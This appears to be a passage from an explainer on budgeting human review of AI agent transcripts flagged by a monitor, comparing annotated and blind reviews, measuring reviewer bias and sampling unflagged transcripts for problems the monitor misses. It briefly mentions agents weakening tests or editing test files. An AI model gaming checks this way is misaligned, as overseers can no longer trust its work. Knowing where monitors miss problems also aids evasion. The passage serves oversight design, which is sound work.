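Every flag gets a review with the AI's annotation visible, because reviewers who see it reach urgent cases fastest and, in the example, miss only 3% of the real problems, compared with 10% for blind reviewers. However, they also wrongly confirm about 48 flags a week. Blind second reviews of all 300 flags would prevent most of these errors, but would take about 370 readings, including third opinions, and the team has only 200 left.

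The 60 blind second reviews are mainly for measuring the bias. After four weeks, 240 flags will have both an annotated and a blind verdict. If the verdicts are independent, that is enough to measure the difference between the shares of flags confirmed with and without annotations to within about 6 points. In this example, the difference is 16 points. Blind reviewers also read the whole transcript, so their findings show how often annotated reviewers overlook a problem like the one at step 61. If that happens often, assigned stretches are worth adding to the annotated reviews.

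The unflagged transcripts get 125 readings because most of the undetected problems are there. Reviewers who see annotations dismiss about 5 real problems a week, while the monitor misses 59. A random sample of 125 would contain a missed problem about once every four weeks. If the team draws half the sample from the highest-scoring tenth of unflagged transcripts, and the scores are as informative as in the earlier example, the sample will contain about one a week. Finding one missed problem can help much more than correcting one mistaken dismissal, because a reviewer who finds a weakened test can have someone search the week's other transcripts for edits to test files.

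The 60 flagged and 125 unflagged transcripts should go into one blind queue in random order, and nobody should read the same transcript twice.

This budget counts all readings equally, though blind ones take longer. If they take twice as long as annotated ones, the team has time for only about 100 a week instead of 200. It can keep the same proportions and wait twice as long for equally precise results. If the difference between blind and annotated verdicts stays small for several months, the team can use most of the 60 slots for second reviews on unflagged transcripts instead, and restore the second reviews whenever the developers change the monitor or the way it explains its flags.
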